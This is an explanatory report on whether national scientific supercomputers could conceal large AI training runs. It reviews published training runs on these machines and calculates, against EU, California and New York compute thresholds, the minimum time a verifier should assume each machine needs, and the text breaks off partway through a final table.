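# National scientific supercomputers as cover for large AI training runs

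## Scientific supercomputers and how they could hide a training run

A scientific supercomputer is a very large computer that researchers use to simulate physical systems, from the weather to the inside of a star. It consists of thousands of nodes (servers that each hold several processors), connected by a network fast enough to let them all work on one problem. Governments pay for most of the largest machines, and national laboratories or public computing centres run them. The same processors can train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some laboratories already use them openly for that. A laboratory could also run a large training job and report it as science, which makes it harder to find out who is training large AI models and where.

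The host is the laboratory or state that runs the supercomputer and declares what work the machine is used for, which is called the declared workload. The verifier, which could be a treaty partner, a regulator, an auditor, or the host's own oversight office, has to judge whether the declaration is true.

The US Department of Energy runs "leadership computing" facilities at its Oak Ridge and Argonne laboratories, and machines of that rank are called leadership-class. Scientists from universities, companies and other laboratories apply to these centres for time. A successful project receives an allocation, a grant of node-hours for a stated purpose (one node-hour is one node for one hour). The scheduler, the software that assigns nodes to users' programs, keeps a job log of who ran what, on how many nodes and for how long.

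Some hosts are less open. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, serves the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, and much of its work is secret. In China, the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen runs LineShine, the fastest machine in the world by the usual ranking. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists its uses: climate and ocean prediction, drug discovery, earthquake and aircraft simulation, and a model of a brain with 86 billion neurons. Much of this work uses AI, and one project trains billion-parameter models of the forces between atoms.

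### Simulation and AI training

A simulation starts from equations. To forecast the weather, a program divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells, stores the pressure, temperature and wind in each, and uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate the values in every cell a few seconds later. It then repeats this step from the new values. One turbulence simulation on LineShine ran for 1.5 million steps.

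An AI model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. The training program multiplies large matrices of parameters by a batch of examples to get predictions, measures the error, works backwards through the same matrices to find which way each parameter should move, and moves each one slightly. It then repeats this with the next batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this process uses.

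Simulation and AI training both consist largely of multiplying and adding, but they differ in how exact the arithmetic has to be. FP64, the 64-bit number format typical of simulation, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. FP16 keeps about three, and BF16, another 16-bit format common in AI, keeps fewer still but covers a wider range of sizes. If a grid cell holds a pressure of 1013 hectopascals and the next step adds 0.1, FP16 rounds the sum back to 1013, because the numbers it can represent near 1013 are half a unit apart. If every step brings a change that small, the simulated pressure never changes. In FP64 the rounding error would be smaller than a trillionth of a hectopascal.

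Training tolerates coarse numbers much better than simulation does. Each adjustment to the parameters is already a noisy estimate from a small random sample of the data, so rounding adds only a little more noise. Developers usually keep a more precise master copy of the parameters so that small adjustments still add up. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, write that simulations need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while machine learning gets by with 32 bits and, increasingly, fewer.

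The divide is only a tendency. The turbulence code on LineShine stores its data in 32 bits and reserves FP64 for the critical steps. Some of the preference for FP64 is habit. In an Oak Ridge National Laboratory article on a mixed-precision benchmark tool, Matheson recalls that researchers used double precision (another name for FP64) for everything because no special hardware existed to make anything else worthwhile. A verifier who finds a lot of low-precision arithmetic on a scientific machine therefore has a reason to ask about it, but the finding doesn't prove that the machine is training AI.

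The same chips can do scientific computing and AI training because an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), does many multiplications and additions at once, whatever the numbers stand for. Processors handle shorter numbers faster. LineShine's LX2 processor has a peak of 60.3 trillion operations a second with 64-bit numbers (FP64), 120.6 trillion with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and 241.2 trillion with 16-bit numbers (FP16). GPUs speed up even more with shorter numbers because their makers add units specifically for low-precision matrix multiplication.

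Chips designed mainly for AI are getting worse at simulation. Dongarra and Luszczek point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation is slower in FP64 than the Hopper generation before it. A host that buys chips with weak FP64 and declares that it will run ordinary simulations should be able to explain the choice.

### Two benchmarks and five machines

The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers since 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November. It ranks them by one test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), in which a machine solves n equations in n unknowns using FP64 throughout. This takes roughly (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is the number of operations divided by the time.

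LineShine's run solved a system of n = 37,647,359 equations. The system has about 1.4 × 10^15 coefficients, which at eight bytes each take up 11.3 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. Solving it takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, or four and a half hours at LineShine's score of 2.198 exaflop/s (2.198 × 10^18 operations a second).

The second benchmark, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI training. The machine solves the same kind of problem but does most of the arithmetic in low precision, then corrects the rough answer in FP64 until it is as accurate as Linpack requires. The score is the number of operations Linpack would have needed divided by the time taken, so it measures equivalent speed and is not quite ordinary FLOP per second.

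The heavy part grows with n³ and the correction much more slowly, so at full scale nearly all the time goes on low-precision matrix multiplication. A critical note on Glenn Lockwood's website, *HPL-MxP*, treats this as a defect, because the score mostly reflects the speed of the low-precision units. Some entrants raised their scores by using 8-bit numbers, and the rules now require at least 16 bits. The same property makes the benchmark useful to a verifier, because a training run also consists mostly of low-precision matrix multiplication. Tom's Hardware describes the benchmark as an approximation of AI training arithmetic, but it is an optimistic one. Real training also has to load data and pass results between nodes in a different pattern, and it generally achieves a smaller share of the chips' peak speed.

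The speeds and power figures in the table come from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). They also hold for the November 2026 list, which TOP500 announced on 16 November with no change in the top ten systems. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the same values for all five machines. The HPL-MxP results are from June and come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), which has no figure for JUPITER.

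| Machine and host | Processors | Linpack (exaflop/s) | Power (MW) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | LX2 CPUs, no separate accelerators | 2.198 | 42.2 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | AMD Instinct MI300A, CPU and GPU in one package | 1.809 | 29.7 | 16.7 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | AMD EPYC CPUs and Instinct MI250X GPUs | 1.353 | 24.6 | 11.4 |
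| Aurora, Argonne National Laboratory, US | Intel Xeon CPU Max and Data Center GPU Max | 1.012 | 38.7 | 11.6 |
| JUPITER Booster, Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | NVIDIA GH200, CPU and GPU in one package | 1.000 | 15.8 | – |

A supercomputer's Linpack rank is a poor guide to what it could do for AI. LineShine leads on Linpack, but El Capitan is about twice as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP and draws 30% less power. Power draw is also a poor guide to computing speed. Aurora and JUPITER have almost the same Linpack speed, but Aurora uses nearly two and a half times as much power. A verifier therefore can't work out a site's computing speed from its power draw without knowing which chips it uses.

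Real simulations run far below Linpack speed. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) attributes this to memory. In most scientific simulations the processors spend their time waiting for data to arrive, and only a few applications, those that consist mainly of dense matrix arithmetic, have gained much from FP16. HPCG, a third benchmark, imitates the more common kind of code. LineShine holds the HPCG record at 22 petaflop/s, which is 1% of its Linpack score. This difference helps with detection, because a job that keeps the arithmetic units busy for weeks looks unlike most simulations to anyone monitoring the machine from inside.

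The TOP500 list is also incomplete, because host institutions run the tests themselves and choose whether to submit the results. In its November notice, TOP500 said nobody had reported another large system from China, but unreported ones may exist. Most commercial AI data centres are not on the list either.

### The concealment question

A host declares that its supercomputer runs simulations, which would explain the large, steady electrical load a verifier sees at the site. The verifier has to determine whether part of that load comes from an undeclared training run.

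A training run hidden on a national scientific supercomputer is hard to detect because the usual grounds for suspicion are missing. If a warehouse with no known tenant started drawing 30 megawatts day and night, someone would ask why. A laboratory with a publicly listed 30-megawatt supercomputer already has an explanation for the power use, as well as for the accelerators, cooling and fast network. Even AI software on the machine is weak evidence of a hidden run when the declared workload includes AI for science.

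These machines are also public, which makes a training run harder to hide. Anyone can look up Frontier's speed and estimate the largest run it could hold. Its users compete for node-hours and would probably notice if a large part of the machine were unavailable for months.

There are two kinds of concealment. In state concealment, a government hides a run from other governments, for example to get around a limit it has agreed to. The deceiver is then the host, which controls the allocation records, job logs and telemetry (automatic measurements of power, temperature, memory and processor activity) and can alter or withhold any of them. A treaty partner can rely on these records only as far as it can check them against something the host doesn't control.

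In user concealment, the user deceives the host. A research group wins an allocation for, say, protein simulation and spends it on training a general-purpose language model, perhaps for a company. The laboratory's own staff are the verifiers, and they have access to every record and no reason to distrust their own instruments. The user controls little beyond the project description and the contents of its programs. A job log that would be conclusive for the laboratory might be almost useless to a foreign inspector examining the same machine.

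The two also differ in scale, since a user has at most the allocation that the host granted, while a state could commandeer the whole machine. They can overlap, as when a ministry directs a secret project inside a laboratory whose other staff know nothing about it. To a treaty partner this is still state concealment, though the other staff are potential witnesses.

As of November 2026, no concealed AI training run of either kind has been publicly documented at a national laboratory. The concern rests on what the machines can do and how good the cover would be. The lack of documented cases is not very reassuring, since a successfully hidden run would leave no public record.

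### Legal thresholds as yardsticks

How much a hidden run would matter depends on its size, and the EU AI Act sets one legal threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, also allows the Commission to classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, and to change the threshold.

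California and New York chose a figure ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York amended its RAISE Act to use the same number, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

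The 10^25 threshold is about 280 times the number of operations in LineShine's four-and-a-half-hour Linpack run, and the 10^26 threshold is about 2,800 times that number. Neither definition distinguishes between precisions, so an FP16 operation counts as much as an FP64 one, and a machine's low-precision speed determines how quickly it could cross either threshold.

These scientific machines are small by commercial standards. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the two biggest AI data centres, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at the equivalent of 2.1 million NVIDIA H100 chips. Frontier has about 38,000 accelerators and El Capitan about 46,000. A secret training run on either could hardly rival the largest commercial runs, but it could still matter under a regulation or treaty with a threshold of 10^25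 or 10^26 operations.

The thresholds are used here only as measures of size. The California act places its duties on developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which owns three of the five machines in the table. Coverage under both laws also depends on the kind of model, not just the amount of computing. In California, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that predicts the forces between atoms would presumably not qualify, however many operations went into it, while a language model trained on the same nodes would.

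## AI models already trained on scientific supercomputers

Researchers openly train AI models on four of the five machines in the table above, and on smaller national machines in France and Switzerland. Their papers describe both finished models and speed tests, and press reports have confused the two. In a speed test, a team trains a very large model for only a few steps to measure how fast the machine works.

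Many of the papers give a figure for utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. If a chip can do 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second and does 60 trillion during training, utilisation is 30%. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or other chips.

### The trillion-parameter test on Frontier

Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, tested language models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Nearly all of the team worked at Oak Ridge.

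Training a trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory, far more than one processor has. Each parameter needs at least 14 bytes: six for a precise master copy and a 16-bit working copy, four for the gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment), and four for a running average of past gradients. Frontier's AMD MI250X chips each consist of two halves that programs treat as separate GPUs, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. In a set of slides, Balaprakash (2024) allowed 20 bytes per parameter and calculated that a single copy of the model needs at least 313 half-chips.

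The team divided each of the model's matrices among the eight half-chips of a node, which have to exchange results after every layer and so need the fastest links. They gave different layers to different nodes, with each node passing its results to the next. Split this way, one copy of the trillion-parameter model took up 512 half-chips. On 3,072 half-chips, they ran six copies at once on different examples and averaged the adjustments.

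Each half-chip has a peak of 191.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The 22-billion-parameter model reached 73.5 trillion (38% of peak), the 175-billion-parameter model 69.2 trillion (36%) and the trillion-parameter model 61.2 trillion (32%).

The team also tested whether the speed held up as they added hardware. When they tripled both the data and the number of half-chips, from 1,024 to 3,072, each half-chip worked as fast as before, which they report as 100% weak scaling. When they spread a fixed amount of data over more half-chips, they kept 87% of the ideal speed-up (strong scaling). Scaling efficiency compares a run with a smaller run on the same machine. It doesn't measure utilisation, so it can be 100% while two-thirds of the chips' capacity goes unused.

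The researchers ran the trillion-parameter model for ten iterations, meaning ten batches of examples, but news reports presented this test as a finished model. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier trained a ChatGPT-sized large language model* credited the researchers with training the model on a fraction of the machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Going big* puts the training at a few hours and about 100 million tokens, and quotes Feiyi Wang, one of the researchers: "We didn't get anywhere near the finish line". The paper's 2023 abstract didn't mention how short the training was. The abstract of the conference version, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2024), adds that the researchers trained the models for "only tens of iterations".

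The model was far from finished, judging by the usual estimate of training compute. For each token, training takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass and about twice as much in the backward pass, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. A trillion parameters and 100 million tokens give 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about one 17,000th of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. Dash and colleagues estimate that a full run on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the EU, California and New York thresholds. That run would last about 20 years on the 3,072 half-chips they used, at the speed they measured.

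Glenn Lockwood, in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, made the same objection to the headlines, noting that the team had run some data through a large model to time it and had no trained model at the end. But he thought the demonstration mattered because earlier tests of this size had all run on NVIDIA chips. Dash and colleagues had converted training software designed for NVIDIA chips to run on AMD chips, apparently without extraordinary effort.

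A speed test also can't show whether the model would have learned anything. Using a large part of Frontier means processing a very large batch of examples at every step. According to the paper, the model's error may start to rise with batches that big, which is a major obstacle to shortening a run by using more of the machine.

The most repeated figure about the study, that it used 8% of Frontier, is also wrong. Tom's Hardware got 8% by dividing the 3,072 "GPUs" in the study by the 37,888 in the whole of Frontier, and Data Center Knowledge's *AI's New Frontier* (2024) says that the team used "just 8% of Frontier's computing power". But the 3,072 are half-chips, as Dash and colleagues explain in a footnote, and the 37,888 are whole chips. The team used 1,536 whole chips, or 4%. Oak Ridge reports that the test ran on 384 of more than 9,400 nodes, which is also about 4%. A verifier who compares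 a host's declaration with a published paper could likewise be wrong by a factor of two if the two documents count GPUs differently.

### A test on nearly half of Frontier

A group led by the University of Maryland later ran a much larger test. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) used their free training program, AxoNN, to train a 320-billion-parameter model on 32,768 of Frontier's half-chips (43% of the machine), at 1.381 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell Prize nomination recognizes efforts to train extreme-scale large language models* describes the same hardware as approximately 16,000 GPUs because it counts whole chips.

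This was also a speed test. Utilisation was 22%, compared with 32% in the Oak Ridge study. The larger scale is the obvious explanation, though the two teams also used different software and different models. Singh and colleagues later fine-tuned a 405-billion-parameter model on Frontier, which means they trained an existing model a little further.

A university group got time on Frontier, one of the fastest scientific computers in the world, through INCITE, the Department of Energy's programme for awarding time on its leadership machines. The stated purpose was to train language models, so nobody had to present the work as a simulation. For a while, the group ran a training program on nearly half of the machine.

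Frontier has also produced finished language models, though smaller ones. Singh and colleagues cite FORGE, a suite of open models for scientific use that an Oak Ridge team trained there, reaching about 28% utilisation in tests on up to 2,048 half-chips. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes tests of 10- and 20-billion-parameter models on up to 48 nodes. Rearranging the data traffic to suit Frontier's network raised the speed per GPU by 71% over an already improved method. This gain required no new hardware, so a utilisation figure measured one year may be too low for the same machine the next.

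### Finished models on Aurora, Jean Zay, Alps and JUPITER

The clearest published example on a US leadership machine comes from Intel, which made the GPUs in Aurora. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, trained two small models from scratch on a full data set of 4 trillion tokens. They used 3,072 of Aurora's 127,488 GPU tiles, or 2.4% of the machine. (A tile, like Frontier's half-chip, is half of a GPU.)

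One of the two, Mula-7B-A1B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Part of each layer consists of 64 small blocks called experts, and the model sends each token through only eight of them. Mula-7B-A1B therefore has 6.9 billion parameters but uses only 1.3 billion for any one token, and only these active parameters count towards training compute:

6 × (1.3 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) ≈ 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP

The EU threshold is about 320 times higher. The model scored 47.3% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing would give 25%. OLMoE, an earlier model that the Allen Institute for AI trained with the same design and data, scored 50.5%.

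Vooturi and colleagues also started training three larger models, stopping each after 100 billion tokens, a fortieth of the data. They scaled training of the largest, which has 220 billion parameters and 10 billion active ones, from 384 to 12,288 tiles with a scaling efficiency of about 90%. Training this model on the full data set would have taken only an estimated 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of the EU threshold, even though its parameter count suggests a frontier-sized run.

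The Lucie team trained its 7-billion-parameter language model on Jean Zay, a supercomputer belonging to a French national centre for scientific computing. Training took about three months and used 574,564 hours of NVIDIA H100 time, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). That was roughly 5% of what the machine's H100 section can provide in a year. The model processed about 2.3 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which works out at about 10^23 FLOP.

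A Swiss public research centre has completed and announced a much larger training run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how a team trained the Apertus language models on Alps, the national research supercomputer, whose main section has 10,752 NVIDIA GH200 chips. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Mula-7B-A1B and nearly two-thirds of the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

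At JUPITER in Germany, researchers trained image models on pictures of human brain tissue. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) reports that the pre-training runs used a total of 315,973 accelerator-hours and 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP. This scientific project took about as much computing as the Lucie language model, so a verifier can't tell from the size of a run which kind of model it produced.

### Chinese machines

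In 2022 a Chinese group published BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on the country's Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) used its GPU-based successor, *BaGuaLu-2*, to train a mixture-of-experts model with 1,040 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active, on 12,288 GPUs. They sustained 2.012 exaflop/s and report 35% utilisation.

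Much of Zhai and colleagues' work on BaGuaLu-2 went into keeping training from crashing. The model routes each token to its own experts, so sometimes too many tokens land on the same GPU and it runs out of memory. In a test on 512 GPUs with a smaller model, the load became badly uneven in about 3% of iterations. With an existing training system, such a crash wasted 284 seconds, as long as 16 normal iterations, before anyone had diagnosed the problem. BaGuaLu-2 shifts or compresses data as the load changes, so training continues. It was 13 to 14% faster than two rival systems at all the sizes the researchers tested. They measured speed and stability, and don't claim to have finished training a trillion-parameter model.

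They also don't name the machine, saying only that the cluster uses "our vendor's GPU", with a 16-bit peak of 480 trillion operations a second and 64 gigabytes of memory. Each node has eight GPUs and four 400-gigabit network links. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar exascale Chinese machine called CNIS. It has 5,632 nodes with the same network links, and each node has eight accelerators, each with 64 gigabytes of memory and a peak of 470 trillion operations a second. If the test did run on CNIS, it used 27% of the nodes. But the peak speeds differ slightly, and another cluster built from the same chips would have much the same specifications. A foreign verifier could therefore read in detail how this training run worked without learning where it took place.

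The figures for LineShine name the machine. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports that it trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model for compressing Earth-observation data at a sustained 1.54 exaflop/s in BF16, with a peak of 2.16. The 40,960 processors have a combined BF16 peak of about 9.8 exaflop/s, so sustained utilisation was a little over 15%. Tom's Hardware doesn't say whether the team trained the model to completion. (It also gives the machine 2.4 million cores, but its own figures multiply out to 12.4 million, the number that Zhou and colleagues use.)

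Zhou and colleagues trained their model of the forces between atoms on both LineShine and CNIS, in 32-bit arithmetic. LineShine reached 1.2 exaflop/s, 24% of its 32-bit peak, and CNIS reached 1.0 exaflop/s, 35.5% of its peak. LineShine was faster only because it has much more hardware. A machine made entirely of CPUs therefore uses a smaller share of its theoretical speed in training than a GPU machine does, but it can still train at exaflop scale, and export controls on GPUs haven't removed that option.

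### What an hour of chip time is worth

A verifier who knows how many chip-hours a project used also needs a utilisation figure to calculate its training compute. The published utilisation figures differ by a factor of ten.

| Run | Machine | Processors | Utilisation | Finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter test, Dash and colleagues | Frontier | 3,072 half-chips | 32% | No |
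| AxoNN, 320 billion parameters, Singh and colleagues | Frontier | 32,768 half-chips | 22% | No |
| AxoNN, 60 billion parameters, Singh and colleagues | Alps | 6,144 GPUs | 23% | No |
| AxoNN, 40 billion parameters, Singh and colleagues | Perlmutter (US) | 4,096 GPUs | 49% | No |
| BaGuaLu-2, Zhai and colleagues | Unnamed, China | 12,288 GPUs | 35% | No |
| Earth-observation model, Tom's Hardware | LineShine | 40,960 CPUs | about 15% | Not stated |
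| Brain-image models, *Samples, Sources, Space* | JUPITER | 64 to 256 GPUs | about 8% (estimate) | Yes |
| Lucie 7B, *Life Cycle Assessment* | Jean Zay | H100 GPUs | about 5% (estimate) | Yes |

Both estimates are the training compute divided by the chip-hours. Lucie used 10^23 FLOP over 574,564 GPU-hours, or about 47 trillion operations per second per GPU, and the JUPITER runs averaged about 83 trillion. The peak for this generation of NVIDIA chip is roughly a thousand trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, as the Alps row implies.

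These numbers are rough because Lucie's hours may include failed attempts and idle time, and training for the JUPITER models may have used some 32-bit arithmetic, which has a lower peak speed. Still, the two finished runs used their chips far less efficiently than the speed tests did. Speed tests are short runs by specialists trying to set a record, while a research group that wants a finished model may settle for software that works, even if it isn't the fastest.

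Companies have done much better than the 22% on Frontier. Singh and colleagues list MegaScale, a production training system, at 55% on 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs and a Google test at 45% on more than 50,000 of Google's own chips. Oak Ridge's Wang called the roughly 30% in the earlier study "decent but not decent enough".

A verifier can't use a research group's typical utilisation as an upper limit. Lucie's training performed about 10^23 FLOP in 574,564 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, the same GPU-hours would have produced about eight times as much. When checking whether a project could have crossed a legal threshold, it is safer to assume that it used its chips as well as the best published runs on similar hardware. The verifier can then lower the estimate if measurements from the machine support it.

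### Open runs as evidence about hidden ones

Given these results, a host can't credibly claim that its machine is unsuited to training language models. Teams have trained them on supercomputers with AMD, Intel and NVIDIA accelerators, and Chinese teams have trained other large models on CPUs alone. Much of the software is free. The Apertus run shows that a national centre can train a model with more than half of 10^25 FLOP on a machine less than half as fast as Frontier at 64-bit arithmetic.

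The published runs are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could keep such a run secret, because all of these teams wanted people to know about their work. They applied for time under their own names and published papers afterwards, some of which competed for prizes. Dash and colleagues also worked with AMD's developers to get the software running. People hiding a run would have to do the same engineering while keeping it from everyone who didn't need to know, and no published run shows how hard that is.

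Because training software is routine at Frontier and Alps, a verifier there has to determine whether a particular run is the one the host declared and how large it was. This is harder than determining whether AI training takes place. Published papers can help a little because they show what a declared run of a given size looks like.

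## Calculating the largest training run a machine could hold

Before a verifier looks for signs of a hidden run, public figures can show whether the machine could have held one of the suspected size. The calculation gives a time:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak 16-bit speed × utilisation × share of the machine used)

The part in brackets is the number of useful operations the run completes each second. The host could have fitted a run that takes three weeks between two maintenance shutdowns, but the verifier can rule out a run that would take ten years.

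AI developers already make this kind of calculation for regulators. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models describes a hardware-based way to estimate training compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers may use either this method or an architecture-based one, and must keep a record of their method. The formula in the previous section, 6 × parameters × tokens, is architecture-based. A verifier rarely knows the parameters or tokens of a hidden run, so the hardware is the better place to start.

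### Where the inputs come from

The verifier chooses a figure for training compute, which can be a legal threshold or an estimate for a known model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that training Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 5 × 10^26.

The number of chips is the number of nodes multiplied by the chips per node. Dongarra lists 9,408 nodes for Frontier with four MI250X chips each, or 37,632 chips. The press figure of 37,888 is 0.7% higher. For El Capitan he gives 11,520 nodes in one place and 11,424 in another, also a difference of less than 1%.

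Figures for peak speed come from the chip maker. AMD gives 383 trillion operations a second for the MI250X in both FP16 and BF16, twice the 191.5 trillion that Dash and colleagues give for a half-chip. For El Capitan's MI300A, AMD gives 980.6 trillion. These are theoretical values. According to a footnote in AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC*, the company's own performance laboratory calculated the peaks of a later chip.

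The peak also depends on the number format. The MI300A is twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a run that did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits could take little more than half the time calculated below. Frontier's MI250X has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

Utilisation comes from published training runs. The share of the machine comes from the host's records or, if those are unavailable, from an assumption. The formula also assumes that the run never stops. Crashes, restarts and maintenance add time, so the results below are minimum times for the assumed utilisation.

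### Frontier at 32% utilisation

The 32% is what Dash and colleagues measured for their trillion-parameter model. For the whole of Frontier, the calculation is:

37,632 chips × 383 × 10^12 = 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP per second at peak

1.44 × 10^19 × 0.32 = 4.61 × 10^18 FLOP per second in training

4.61 × 10^18 × 86,400 seconds = 3.98 × 10^23 FLOP per day

Dividing each training compute by the last figure gives the number of days.

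| Training compute (FLOP) | What it corresponds to | Time on all of Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU threshold for systemic risk | 25 days |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (estimate) | 50 days |
| 10^26 | California and New York threshold | 251 days |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens | 301 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (estimate) | 3.4 years |

The EU also has a lower threshold. WilmerHale reports that the Commission presumes a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP to be a general-purpose model, a category with lighter duties than those for systemic risk. Frontier could reach that threshold in six hours.

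Lockwood made a similar estimate from the range that Dash and colleagues give for a trillion-parameter model, 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and got 4.4 to 146 days on all of Frontier. (The lower figure should be 4.8, because he rounded down too far.) He assumed that every chip ran constantly at its peak speed, and he warned that the method was very suspect, partly because he hadn't checked where the range came from. At 32% utilisation, his range becomes 15 days to 15 months.

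### How much utilisation changes the answer

Training time is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a run takes twice as long if utilisation is half the assumed figure. The next table repeats the Frontier calculation with utilisation figures from the previous section.

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lucie 7B on Jean Zay | 161 days | 4.4 years |
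| 22% | 320-billion-parameter test on 43% of Frontier | 37 days | 1 year |
| 32% | Trillion-parameter test on 4% of Frontier | 25 days | 251 days |
| 38% | 22-billion-parameter test on Frontier | 21 days | 211 days |
| 55% | MegaScale, a company's system on NVIDIA chips | 15 days | 146 days |

The higher figures are safer for a verifier, for the reasons given in the previous section. Nobody has published 55% on Frontier's AMD chips, so 15 days is a pessimistic assumption for a verifier, while tests on the machine directly support 21 to 25 days.

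A verifier doesn't need to estimate utilisation when a team has published its total speed. The short test on 43% of Frontier ran at 1.381 exaflop/s, and 10^25 FLOP at that speed would take 84 days. BaGuaLu-2 reached 2.012 exaflop/s on an unnamed Chinese machine, also in a short test, and at that speed the same run would take 58 days.

### Checking peak figures against HPL-MxP

Scores on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP provide a check on the makers' peak figures. A machine that sticks to 16-bit arithmetic can't score above its 16-bit peak, so the peak must be at least as high as the score. Training should run slower than the score because the benchmark is easier than training.

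| Machine | Calculated 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Score as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 14.4 | 11.4 | 79% |
| LineShine | 10.9 | 7.92 | 72% |
| El Capitan | 45.2 | 16.7 | 37% |

LineShine's peak comes from the 22,680 nodes that Dongarra lists, at 482.4 trillion operations a second each, and the El Capitan row uses his higher node count. The figures for Frontier and LineShine look reasonable, but El Capitan's benchmark score is oddly low. At 32% utilisation, El Capitan would train at 14.5 exaflop/s, or 87% of its benchmark score, while Frontier would train at only 40% of its own. Perhaps the El Capitan team ran the benchmark on part of the machine or hadn't finished tuning it, or perhaps the chips can't get near their 16-bit peak on a problem this large. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take El Capitan eight days at 32% of peak, or 17 days at 40% of its benchmark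 score. A verifier who wants to know the worst case should use the eight-day figure.

The table below uses an assumed training speed for Aurora 2% higher than Frontier's, because Aurora scored about 2% higher on the benchmark, at 11.6 exaflop/s. If Aurora's training speed is as close to its benchmark score as El Capitan's appears to be, the real times would be about half as long as those in the table.

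LineShine's result has caused some confusion about what the machine can do. Harold (2026), in *China's LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, notes that LineShine's HPL-MxP score is only 3.6 times its Linpack score. TOP500 gives 8.4 times for Frontier and 11.5 times for Aurora. Harold infers from this small multiple that LineShine has no dedicated low-precision hardware, and concludes that US export controls have so far stopped China from building an AI supercomputer.

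But the multiple compares LineShine with its own very high Linpack score. In absolute terms, its HPL-MxP score is about 70% of Frontier's. Dongarra also reports that every core has matrix units that handle FP16 and BF16, and that the 16-bit peak is four times the 64-bit peak, so a multiple of 3.6 is close to the most the design allows. At 32% utilisation, LineShine would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 33 days. At the 1.54 exaflop/s that Tom's Hardware reported for the machine's Earth-observation model, it would take 75 days, which is slow by the standards of AI companies.

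### Using part of a machine

A host that wants to hide a run may prefer to leave most of the machine to its usual users. The table shows how long the four training runs would take using all, half or a tenth of each machine, at 32% utilisation (or the Aurora equivalent).

| Machine | Share used | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 100% | 25 days | 50 days | 301 days | 3.4 years |
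| | 50% | 50 days | 100 days | 1.6 years | 6.9 years |
| | 10% | 251 days | 1.4 years | 8.2 years | 34 years |
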